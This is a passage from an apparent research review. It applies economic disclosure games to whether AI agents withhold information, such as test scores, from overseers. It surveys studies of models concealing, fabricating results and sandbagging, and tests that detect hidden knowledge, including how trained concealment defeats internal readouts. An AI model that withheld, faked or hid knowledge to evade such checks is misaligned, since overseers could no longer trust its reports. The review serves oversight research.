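The findings about receivers are the most likely to carry over, because a person reading an AI system's report faces much the same problem as the receiver in these experiments. A developer's situation is closest to the versions without feedback, because when an agent reports no score, the developer seldom learns what it was. If a fault appears weeks later, little connects it to a missing line in a report.

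Developers may well be worse at interpreting silence than the students in Jin and colleagues' experiment, who saw an empty space and knew that someone had chosen to leave it empty. A work report has no empty space where an unmentioned test would have gone, and the developer may not know that the test exists. Adding a field for every expected result would make omissions visible, but Farina and Leccese's receivers could see the gap and still guessed as if it meant nothing. Penczynski and colleagues' result suggests that competition between vendors could make a developer choosing among their agents less careful.

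The experiments support more direct training. An organisation could rerun the test on some of the silent modules and immediately show each developer the score next to their own estimate. Circulating a table of how often agents disclose would be cheaper, but a similar approach failed in the laboratory. However, none of the participants were professional overseers, and a developer who has been misled a few times may already be more suspicious than a student in a 90-minute session.

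Much less of what was found about senders applies to AI systems. Many students revealed evidence they would have benefited from hiding, perhaps because they disliked deceiving people. An AI system's readiness to disclose depends on how its developers trained it, and the students' behavior is not evidence of what that training produces. The students also predicted receivers' guesses well, possibly because senders and receivers came from the same population. Experiments that use language models as senders have to test separately how readily the models disclose and how well they predict receivers' guesses.

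The method for company records could work for coding agents if a developer reran the test on every module, including those with no reported score. The developer could then estimate how often agents skip the test from the share of good modules that had no reported score. The method's weakest assumption would be even less reliable here, because an agent has no score to report when a module crashes the test. The developer would mistake the crash for a withheld result.

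## Experiments with language models as senders and overseers

Researchers have run games in which a language model plays the sender, the receiver or both. In most of them, the sender always has the information and both sides know this, so q is 1. These experiments show whether models leave things out when doing so could help them and how other models interpret the omissions, but not whether a model hides less when its overseer is more confident that the model has the information.

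### A game with costly claims and limited checks

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk, in which one model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The sender sees 12 or 24 attributes, each with a value from 0 to 4, and chooses which to mention. It gains when the receiver's estimates of some attributes are high, as the coding agent does, and when the estimates of others are accurate. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff.

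The receiver can check only half of the attributes, and it can pay for just two to four checks per game in the smaller version and three to eight in the larger one. It then estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out. If a reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion. Senders are not limited to truthful claims, because nobody can check the other half of the attributes.

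Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. Mahmud and colleagues measured omission as the share of attributes the sender left out, weighted by their importance to the sender. Pessimism is how far the receiver's estimates of omitted attributes fell below the prior average, again weighted by importance. The ratings below summarise how each model did against the others, averaged over both game sizes.

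| Model | Rating as sender | Omission, 12 attributes | Omission, 24 attributes | Rating as receiver | Pessimism, 12 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.66 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

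Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. This fits four of the five models, whose sender and receiver ratings have a rank correlation of −0.8, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. But GPT-4.1-mini was the worst in both roles, and including it raises the correlation to 0.1. Five models are too few to establish whether the pattern holds. (The correlations and other worked figures in this section are original calculations.)

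The omission scores are hard to interpret because they ignore the values of the attributes. A sender that hides only attributes with bad values can get the same score as one that omits attributes at random to save on claim costs. GPT-4.1-mini comes closest to a truthful-only sender, since it scored zero for false claims in both sizes of game. It still left out more than half of what mattered, which could be strategy or just a habit of writing short reports.

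Leaving out a lot did not seem to help senders. The two models that omitted the most in the smaller game had the lowest ratings as senders. However, a judge model scored Gemini's written statements at about 1 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with nearly 4 for the others, so omission may not explain its poor results.

MixTalk also instructed senders to maximise their payoff and to give plausible reasons for omissions, such as information not being available yet. Since the senders always had the information, this amounted to asking them to feign ignorance. MixTalk therefore measures how well models withhold information on request more than how readily they do it unasked.

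The best evidence of selective withholding comes from a further comparison that used only Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When claims cost nothing and the receiver could check none of them, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped fabricating, but it omitted more and revealed the favourable attributes. Better checks on what an agent says may therefore lead it to leave more out, although one pair of models is thin evidence for a general rule.

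### How models interpret what is missing

In the same comparison, GPT-5-mini became less pessimistic about omitted attributes as claims became easier to verify. It should have become more pessimistic, because silence is much stronger evidence of bad news when the sender cannot lie than when it can make up any value.

Other receivers also inferred little from omissions. In the games with 24 attributes, the pessimism scores of Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini were −0.01, 0.00 and −0.02, even though senders left out more than in the smaller games. On balance, these models assumed average values for the omitted attributes, much as Farina and Leccese's human receivers did.

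That is not necessarily a mistake. A sender that gains from an accurate estimate can safely skip an attribute whose value is average, and a sender may skip others to save the cost of a claim. The pessimism score compares estimates with the prior average rather than the true average of what was hidden, which Jin and colleagues used, so it cannot show whether a receiver was too trusting.

Some models handle evidence fairly well when they can see it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models acting as a court that received evidence from historical London trials piece by piece. Where the pieces were roughly independent, the larger models' beliefs about guilt correlated moderately with the correct probabilities, and smaller models were less consistent. But the evidence arrived on a fixed schedule and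 the court eventually saw all of it, so a missing piece never meant that someone was hiding it.

To learn from silence, a receiver also has to reason about why the sender said nothing. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gives some indirect evidence that this is hard. Three AI traders, each with part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, took turns buying and selling in a prediction market and had to infer from the others' trades what they knew. In the hardest of four versions, the final price was close to the truth in 18.7% of markets with the earlier models and 16.7% with frontier models from April 2026. In the two easiest versions, the figures for the frontier models were 80.6% and 100%.

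Unraveling also requires several steps of reasoning about what others know and do. But a model could learn from feedback to distrust silence without that reasoning, as many of Jin and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

### Withholding private signals in a market

In all of Galanis's markets, traders wrote private notes that only they would see later, and in some they could also post public comments. In the markets with both, the private notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40. Galanis treats the gap as a sign of information hoarding, but the private notes may have been longer because they had to justify the trade.

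For a more direct measure, Gemini 3 Flash classified each public comment as revealing the trader's signal, avoiding it or stating the opposite. Traders became less candid in the harder versions. They also became less candid after reading a summary of earlier results, which mentioned that public comments had not made markets more accurate. The analysis places withholding between honesty and lying on a single scale, so it is unclear how much of either change was withholding rather than lying.

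If traders were withholding strategically, they should have been more candid on their last turn, when revealing their signal could no longer hurt their profits because they would not trade again. But the first and second traders were hardly more candid on their last turns than before. Candour instead peaked in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible final rounds of a market.

A peak appeared in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where the trader acting in that round still had another trade to make. The third trader always acted in these rounds, so its position may explain the pattern just as well as the round numbers do. Neither explanation suggests much planning. Telling traders to maximise profits over all their remaining rounds, not just the current one, also had no robust effect on their candour.

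Every trader knew which signals the others had received, but not what those signals were. Even a trader that withheld a signal perfectly therefore could not have pretended to lack it, as a player can in Dye's game.

### Concealment when the reader does not already know

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a change in the overseer's confidence. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had received a tip about an unannounced merger and bought shares. Its manager then asked questions such as "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?" Shkolnikov measured the probability each model assigned to the truthful and the concealing answer before the software selected one.

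In one condition, the manager had already seen the tip, while in the other, the manager knew only what the system reported about the trade's origin. Neither answer affected the profits. The table gives the increase in the models' preference for concealment, in percentage points, when the manager did not know.

| Type of question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 33 | 13 |
| "Yes" admits receiving the tip | 59 | 25 |
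| "No" admits receiving the tip | 8 | 1 |

Both models concealed less from a manager they could not fool, which fits the disclosure game. The size of the effect depends so much on wording that an evaluator who asked Gemma only one type of question could report an effect of 59 points or 8, depending on the type.

The models had to answer yes or no, so they could conceal the tip only by falsely claiming ignorance. If a coding agent also falsely claimed ignorance when asked for a score, asking it would be useless.

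This experiment also differs from a change in q. The informed manager knew the tip itself, whereas an overseer with q = 1 knows only that the agent has a score and has to infer what it is. Shkolnikov tried a follow-up in which the manager's records showed when the trade took place but did not name a source. The models did not reliably distinguish this condition in checks of their understanding, and the follow-up was inconclusive.

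The disclosure game also assumes that concealment responds to payoffs, but the evidence for that here is weak. On questions where "yes" was an admission, an instruction to maximise quarterly returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected profits and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points. A system pursuing profit should have become more candid when concealment forfeited profits. But the models also did poorly on checks of whether they understood the payoffs, so they may have misread the incentive rather than ignored it.

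### What a later answer can reveal

An overseer who asks an agent afterwards what it knew may get a misleading answer, as Shkolnikov's secret-choice test shows. Each model saw ten numbered options and was told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run of a given model then contained the same text, so the model's internal state was also the same, and any choice it held was the same in every run. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers ranged over all ten.

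When the instructions stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. They could retain a secret that was in their context, but they also reported secrets that had never existed. A coding agent that admits it "knew" a module would fail may likewise have formed that view only when someone asked. An experiment on withholding should therefore inform the agent by putting the score in its context, rather than infer what it knew from what it says later.

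One false answer is also weak evidence that a model prefers to deceive, because language models usually pick their output partly at random. In another test, the models answered questions about an equipment log they could see. When the settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, and in some of these cases the model had given the true answer the higher probability. A single missing score is similarly weak evidence of a policy of withholding, so researchers need many runs.

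Even a consistent preference for false answers could be an ordinary error, so Shkolnikov suggests testing whether the preference depends on what the model could gain by misleading someone. Shkolnikov also warns against concluding that a model invented a deceptive strategy or has deceptive goals of its own. Adding an explicit concealment tactic to the prompt raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with a prompt that gave only an objective and a reason to conceal.

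That last warning matters less to a developer deciding whether to trust an agent's silence. If an agent hides low scores because a prompt or a training reward encouraged it, the developer is as badly informed as if the agent had hidden them without such encouragement.

### Models that say too much or invent results

In Dye's model, a sender can always stay silent, and an ignorant sender has nothing to disclose. Neither is always true of language models.

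In the party game Chameleon, everyone except one player knows a secret word. The informed players try to identify the ignorant one without giving the word away. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that informed models revealed too much and won far less often than even trivial strategies would have. In *SocialGym* (2026), among games in which nobody had already given the secret word as a clue, informed players said it outright during discussion in 68% of games for GPT-5-mini and 96% for GPT-4o. Models that reveal this much would be poor strategic senders, whatever their incentives.

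Training can reduce how much private information models leak. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small models to act for a user in dealings such as price negotiations. The reward rose with progress on the user's task and fell when another model could infer the user's private information from a reply. In single exchanges, the trained 8-billion-parameter models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less.

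Withholding served the user here, and negotiating well often requires it. The training penalised disclosing particular private facts, whether or not they were flattering, so it did not teach the models to show good news and hide bad news. But it did reward them according to what a reader could infer, as a disclosure game does.

Agents that lack information often pretend to have it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The models typically guessed results, swapped in other sources or fabricated files without telling the user. Telling them not to do this helped only a little. If coding agents that could not run a test invented scores instead of staying silent, a larger share of the agents that stayed silent would be withholding results. The developer would also have to check every reported score.

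Weak oversight makes deception more common, at least in some tasks. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on pairs of tasks that were identical except that one included an inducement to deceive. One type of inducement was a gap in checking, such as a system that verifies only that all attachments are present and accepts the agent's account of reviewing them. In tasks that used tools, such gaps raised every model's deception rate.

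Across all the inducements, the average deception rate was 37% in coding tasks, 51% in tool-use tasks and 87% in long tasks with many steps. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rate was lowest in coding because executable tests make false claims about code easier to expose. This explanation does not fit every model. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 68% of coding tasks and 36% of tool-use tasks, and Claude Opus 5 had a similar gap.

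These rates count false claims and fabricated evidence as well as omissions, so they don't measure how often models withhold information. Omissions are also harder to label. Human reviewers agreed with the judge model on 97% of a sample, and the disagreements were mainly about implicit concealment.

### An experiment that would measure a threshold

Targeted searches of research preprints found no study that sets or varies the probability q that a language model is informed. The nearest design is in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), where an agent can pay to learn a fact that matters to another agent and then decide whether to pass it on. The agent itself therefore chooses whether to be informed. Models can withhold information on instruction and after training, but it is unknown whether they have a disclosure threshold that falls as q rises.

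The coding example could be turned into such an experiment fairly directly:

1. The researcher draws a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. With probability q, the agent's context includes the test output with that score. Otherwise, it shows that the test could not run.
2. The agent chooses whether to attach the output. Software writes the report from this choice, so the agent can neither change the score nor add an excuse.
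3. An overseer who knows q but not whether the test ran estimates the score, and the agent's reward is that estimate.
4. The researcher repeats this with q at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99, and tells both sides the value each time.

The ignorant agents must really lack the score, because agents that have seen it and are asked to act as if they had not may use it anyway. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), most replies from open models playing characters used information that the characters could not have perceived, even though most of the models correctly identified what the characters could perceive.

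The agent's threshold is the score at which it attaches the output half the time. The uniform model predicts that this threshold falls from 0.414 to 0.091 as q rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Researchers would need the disclosure rate at each score, because a strategic agent and a forgetful one can have the same average rate. At q = 0.75, a strategic agent discloses every score above one third, which is two thirds of its scores. An agent that forgets a third of its scores at random also discloses two thirds, but its disclosure rate is the same for good and bad scores.

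A threshold that doesn't change with q would still be ambiguous, because an agent that expects the overseer to estimate 0.5 after every silence should hide all scores below 0.5, whatever q is. One version of the experiment should therefore give the agent the exact estimate the overseer will make after silence. If that estimate is 0.333, a strategic agent's threshold is 0.333 for every q. If the threshold still changed with q, something other than the reward would be affecting the agent, such as a reluctance to omit what the overseer expects to see.

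Another version should reward low estimates. This reverses the predictions, so at q = 0.75 the agent should hide scores above 0.667. An agent that still hid low scores would not be responding to its reward. Given Shkolnikov's results, researchers should also vary the wording and check that the agent understands both q and the payoff.

The experiment would need many runs, because raising q from 0.75 to 0.9 changes the predicted choice only for scores between 0.240 and 0.333, or about 93 of every 1,000 informed runs. If the agent does not learn between runs, researchers can use scores in this range more often without affecting its choices. They could not do this while training an agent, because it would learn from the altered mix of scores.

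Explicit instructions might also reveal the purpose of the test. Xu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tasks with one inducement and 19.3% with four. Its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57%. They think the combined inducements made the manipulation more obvious. A prompt that states the reward for silence could have the same effect, and the agent might then disclose more than it would in ordinary work.

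Training agents on the reward without describing it to them would avoid some of this and directly test whether reward alone produces withholding. The threshold should settle at the predicted value if the grader gave the correct estimate for silence, and at 0.5 if it always treated a missing score as average.

Overseers need a separate test, with a simple program as the sender. Suppose the program hides scores below a third and q is 0.75. An overseer who knows this should estimate 0.333 after silence. An overseer who ignores concealment would estimate 0.5, and one who treats every silence as concealment would estimate 0.167.

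People and language models could both take this test. Researchers could also use models to simulate overseers who trust silence too much. Cheng and colleagues found that large models can follow instructions for updating their beliefs, including a rule that moves the correct answer a fixed fraction of the way back towards the starting belief. Setting that fraction at 40% would reproduce the average error that Jin and colleagues found in receivers without feedback.

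## Tests of whether a model knows what it does not say

In the experiment proposed above, the researcher knows whether the agent has a score because they decide what goes into its context. Nobody has a comparable record of what a model learned in training. Suppose a coding agent delivers a module that uses a library with a known fault, and its report doesn't mention the fault. The developer can't judge whether the agent withheld anything without first finding out whether the model knew about the fault.

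### What a pass and a failure prove

The developer could ask the model the question in a capability evaluation, a test of what a system can do or knows. A correct answer in the model's own words is strong evidence of knowledge, since a model is unlikely to guess a specific fault. The main risk is that the model got the answer in a way the developer did not intend. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore reads the transcripts of its published capability evaluations by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results.

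A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a correct one, because the model may not know the answer, may know it but fail to recall it, or may be holding it back, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research has observed that models often fail a test in a minimal set-up and then succeed once they have tools or a better set-up.

How much a wrong answer proves depends on how often a model that knew would have given it. Suppose the developer thinks the model is as likely as not to know about the fault, so q is 0.5, and asks a question with four options. A model that knows answers correctly 90% of the time, and a model that doesn't know guesses. A wrong answer then lowers q to 0.12. But if half of the models that know would deliberately answer wrongly, a wrong answer lowers q only to 0.42. (This and the other worked figures in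 this section are original calculations.)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful behavior. If a method works 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on safe ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If it works 90% of the time on both, a failed attempt is no evidence. When dangerous models hold back, the method works on them less often, possibly as rarely as on safe models, and testers cannot tell from the failed attempts that this has happened.

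*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that behavioral tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not an upper bound unless the model cooperates. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes can work out how a weaker model would reply and give the same answer. Harder questions do not help, because the model can imitate the weaker one on those too. The proof assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things and can compute the right imitation, which real models may manage only roughly.

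A model can escape detection with only a rough imitation of ignorance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours, the second team had classified one model correctly and had wrongly accused all three honest ones. In a further 80 hours, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both models that were hiding abilities. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

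The success of training is consistent with Mahran's proof, which treats a retrained model as a different system. Training is less useful to outsiders. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the same exercise, points out that external testers often lack the access needed to train a model, and that examples of perfect performance are hard to produce for open-ended tasks.

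Google DeepMind argued that one of its models was incapable of scheming, partly because it did badly on tests of stealth and situational awareness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have had the means and the incentive to do badly on purpose. On that view, the results are only lower bounds on the model's abilities, and the argument assumes the inability it is meant to establish.

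### One fact and an average score

If a model answers 95% of questions about software correctly, a developer can set q at 0.95 without testing for the particular fault only if two conditions hold. The fault must be a random draw from the questions in the test, and answering a test question must be the same as having the fact available while writing a module.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that different measures of a model's knowledge can give very different results. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the original article. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which ran in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had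 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but the models could not recall 25% to 33% of them without first reasoning in writing.

So q depends on what "informed" means. If it means the fact is stored somewhere in the model, q is about 0.97 and the threshold in the uniform example is 0.15. If it means the model can recall the fact without reasoning about it, q is about 0.7 and the threshold is 0.35. The second meaning seems to better fit an agent busy writing code, with no particular reason to think about library faults.

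Neither figure applies to any one fact. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had encoded rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but were much worse at recalling them, often by more than 25 percentage points. A fault in a minor library is likely to be rarer than most facts in Wikipedia. Models also had trouble producing the answers to reverse questions, although they could pick those answers out of a list as well as they could for direct questions. A model might name the fault when asked about the library but fail to name the library when given a description of the fault.

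Models also leave out things they could easily recall. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and looked for problems solved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. Shigemura found none, even in the fiction. When asked directly for such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of attempts.

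This study is small and covers a narrow subject, one person did all the labelling, and the direct requests nearly named the answer. Still, it is a clear case of models leaving out something they knew, with no apparent incentive to conceal it. The models seem to have learned that certain content doesn't belong in certain kinds of text. If reports on finished code rarely mention library faults, an agent could leave one out for the same reason, and the developer would know no more than if the agent had hidden it.

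### Asking the model what it knows

Overseers could tell concealment from ignorance by asking a model directly if models reliably knew, and admitted, where their knowledge ends. Models tested in 2025 did poorly at this. On *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of difficult factual questions, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates, which measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, were 64% and 81%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore got about 39 right and 49 wrong, and declined to answer about 12.

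Accuracy and self-knowledge are partly separate skills. In the same tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku knew less than the leading models but had a low hallucination rate. Training can affect the second skill, though not always in the same way: *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) studies models trained to predict their own accuracy, and its title gives the main result. ("Metacognition" is knowledge of one's own knowledge.)

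In the coding example with q at 0.9, a direct question lowered the threshold from 0.240 to 0.187 when half of the ignorant agents could truthfully say they had no score. GPT-5 abstained on about one in five of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. If one in five ignorant agents said "no" and the rest said they were unsure, the threshold would be 0.222, barely an improvement over 0.240. But GPT-5 mostly gave a wrong answer instead of saying it was unsure, and a wrong answer is worse for the developer than silence.

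A model that conceals an answer may also conceal that it has one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied a case that arose outside research. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misreport politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer accurately, so they evidently have some of the information. Over ten attempts per question, one small Qwen model revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%.

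Casademunt and colleagues then asked the models to judge their own earlier answers. When an answer was presented as another model's, the censored models spotted falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored judge did. Asking a model to confess to its own inaccuracies was much less reliable, and the small Qwen model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A developer might similarly show a finished report to a fresh copy of the model as if someone else had written it. It is unclear whether this would reveal information the model left out, because the experiment was about false statements, which, unlike omissions, appear in the text.

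### Reading recognition from internal activity

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to distinguish a model that does not know something from one that will not say it. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. A suspect who recognises the true detail tends to respond more strongly to it, whatever he says.

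In Dingeto's version, the model sees a multiple-choice question, and the examiner records its internal activity at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each option. Each recording is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The method first needs some questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal. For each of these, Dingeto subtracts the average recording of the wrong options from the recording of the correct one, and then averages the differences:

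w = average over known questions of (x_correct − average x_wrong)

The result, w, is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to distinguish options the model takes to be correct. For a new question, each option j gets a score that measures how far its recording x_j points in that direction:

r_j = x_j · w

The highest-scoring option is the readout's estimate of which answer the model recognises as correct. Ten known questions were enough to find a usable direction. The signal was strong only in the middle layers and faded towards the output, which fits the idea that the model first identifies the right answer and later replaces it.

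Dingeto tested the method on models that researchers had made to hide answers. The "unknown-item baseline" in the table is how often the readout picks the correct option on questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Random guessing would score 0.25.

| Models tested | Correct option recognised | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five families, hiding answers on instruction | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
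| Gemma 2 9B, trained to hide answers | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to hide answers by imitating a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Two altered models from other researchers | 0.90 and 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The first four rows are good evidence that the right answer was present while the models gave wrong ones. The third is noticeably weaker than the rest, but it may be the most realistic, because a model that imitates a less capable one is also the hardest to catch from its answers. The direction appears to influence how the model chooses. When Dingeto added it to the recording of a wrong option, Gemma picked that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

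The last row covers unlearning, altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. After unlearning, the readout detected barely more than it would for questions the model had never been able to answer. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, recognition fell to the baseline in that subject. It also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry, but the readout could still identify many answers in both.

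All of these scores require knowing the correct option. An overseer who doesn't know it can compare the readout's scores for the option it favors and the option the model chose, and treat a large gap as a sign of concealment. Dingeto tested this by pairing hidden answers with unknown ones and counting how often the hidden one had the larger gap. It did in 72% of pairs for the Gemma model Dingeto had trained, and in 89% and 85% for the two models from other researchers. Chance would be 50%. A detector that used only the models' outputs scored 65%, 85% and 86%, in the same order.

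Examining the internals of the two outside models added little, because they gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which was already visible in their outputs. It helped more when models concealed confidently. In a separate comparison on Gemma, the output-based detector fell from 99% to 68% as the model grew more confident in its wrong answers, while the internal detector stayed near 95%.

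The method has serious limits. To run the gap detector, the overseer needs both a copy of the model from before anyone altered it and a question with a list of possible answers. Dingeto extended the readout to free-form questions by collecting candidate answers from the model's own replies. But Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can hold a right answer internally and practically never produce it, so this approach would miss such answers.

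Calderon and colleagues' results on reverse questions show that recognising an answer in a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted. A strong readout therefore doesn't establish that the agent could have volunteered the fact.

Training can make the readout fail. Dingeto trained a model to conceal answers and suppress the recognition signal at the same time. Recognition on the hidden answers fell to 0.34, against a baseline of 0.31, and the model kept most of its ability when it was not concealing. More powerful readouts at the same place in the network did no better. Dingeto therefore claims only that the method works on models that have not been trained to evade it.

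### Looking for concealment in outputs alone

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, used a different kind of test and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They made models hide their knowledge of a subject such as athletes, wars or philosophy. They then asked these models, and unaltered versions of them, to write short stories unrelated to the hidden subject, and trained a classifier to tell from a story whether the model that wrote it was hiding something.

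The classifier was right about 98% of the time when models had been trained to conceal information, even for models and subjects it had not seen before. That training had made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive. When models were instead told to conceal information, accuracy was at most 73%, even with a classifier trained on stories from the model being audited. Such classifiers did no better than chance on Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Among Qwen models, instructed concealment became steadily harder to detect as model size increased. Using a larger classifier did not help.

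Ten computer science students read stories from an 8-billion-parameter model and detected concealment better than chance, with 64% accuracy when the model had been instructed to conceal and 70% when it had been trained to. But they hardly agreed on which stories were suspicious, especially when the model had been instructed, so their judgment of any single story was unreliable.

These results are compatible with Dingeto's because the two tests measure different things. Dingeto's examiner has a specific question, its possible answers and a view of the model's internal activity, and wants to know whether the model recognises one of the answers. The auditor in *Seamless Deception* has none of these and wants to know whether the model is hiding anything on any subject. A large model may follow an instruction to hide facts about athletes more precisely than a small one does, in which case its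 stories about other things would contain no trace of concealment.

The readout's success also does not show that it would work at the scale of Llama3-70B, where output-based detection failed. Dingeto's main model has only 9 billion parameters. Finding out how much of the difference comes from access to internal activity, and how much from knowing what to ask, would require running both tests on the same large models with the same hidden facts.

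### Whether unlearning erases or hides

Unlearning would be an ideal check on tests of this kind if researchers could be sure that it had removed the knowledge. They would then know that the model once had the knowledge and no longer does, so a good test should register ignorance and not concealment. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of what researchers call unlearning only stops a model from saying things. They would keep the word for methods whose result is practically indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. That standard is hard to check because retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes methods guaranteed to meet it as infeasible for models of that size.

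Dingeto's results favor erasure. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, found the opposite with another internal measure. They compared a model's activity on a question about, say, Harry Potter with its activity on the same question after replacing the identifying names. For a subject the model knows, the differences across many questions point in similar directions, and for an unknown subject they scatter. The best measures of scatter separated Harry Potter from authors invented for a benchmark in all ten models. (Part of this may be down to variety, since the invented authors are several people and Harry Potter is one fictional world.)

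Unlearning methods that mainly change a model's outputs left this pattern largely intact. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model no longer reproduced any of the forbidden text, but the pattern had hardly changed. RMU, a method that acts directly on internal activity, changed the pattern more but did not eliminate it. RMU is also the method that Dingeto found most complete.

The two measures may detect different things. Dingeto's measure depends on whether the model can tell the right answer from wrong ones, while Peleg and colleagues' depends on whether it treats a set of questions as belonging to one familiar subject. Someone who read the Harry Potter books long ago might recognise that every question is about them but be unable to answer any. The two studies also used different models and subjects, so this explanation needs a direct test.

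Another test for hidden knowledge is how quickly a model relearns it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model that had apparently forgotten a secret produced it again after a single step of training on that secret, and a probe of the model's internal activity could detect the secret the whole time. A model might also learn a short secret quickly from scratch, so the probe is the better evidence. The secret did not return during fifty steps of training on other material, which suggests that ordinary further training need not reverse the apparent forgetting.

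Internal measures predict recovery only loosely. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested one such measure across a range of unlearned models. Models that retained more access to the knowledge by this measure tended to recover more of it with retraining (a correlation of 0.35) and to recover it in fewer steps (−0.70). The measure could not be used to show that any particular fact was gone. When the researchers trained models to score well on it, the scores improved, but more of the knowledge came back. As with Dingeto's readout, the measure stopped being informative once training had targeted it.

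Part of the disagreement is about what "erased" should mean. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can bring it out, and accepts that retraining might restore some of it. That standard is weak for dangerous knowledge, because an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model. But it seems about right for the disclosure game. If an agent could state a fact only after being retrained, it could not have reported that fact, so the agent was ignorant for the purpose of q.

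### What a readout does to q and the threshold

Suppose a developer had a readout that could tell whether a coding agent has a test score, and that it was as accurate as Dingeto's was on the trained Gemma model. It gives a positive result for 85% of informed agents and 30% of ignorant ones. The developer starts with q at 0.5. Out of 200 hand-offs, 100 agents are informed and 85 of them test positive, along with 30 of the 100 ignorant agents. The probability that an agent with a positive result is informed is therefore

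0.85 / (0.85 + 0.30) ≈ 0.74

If the agent knows the test result before it reports, a positive result lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.34, using the formula from the uniform example. The agent then shows scores between 0.34 and 0.41 that it would otherwise have withheld. A negative result lowers q to 0.18 and raises the threshold to 0.48.

| q before the readout | Threshold | q after a positive result | Threshold | q after a negative result | Threshold |
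|---|---|---|---|---|---|
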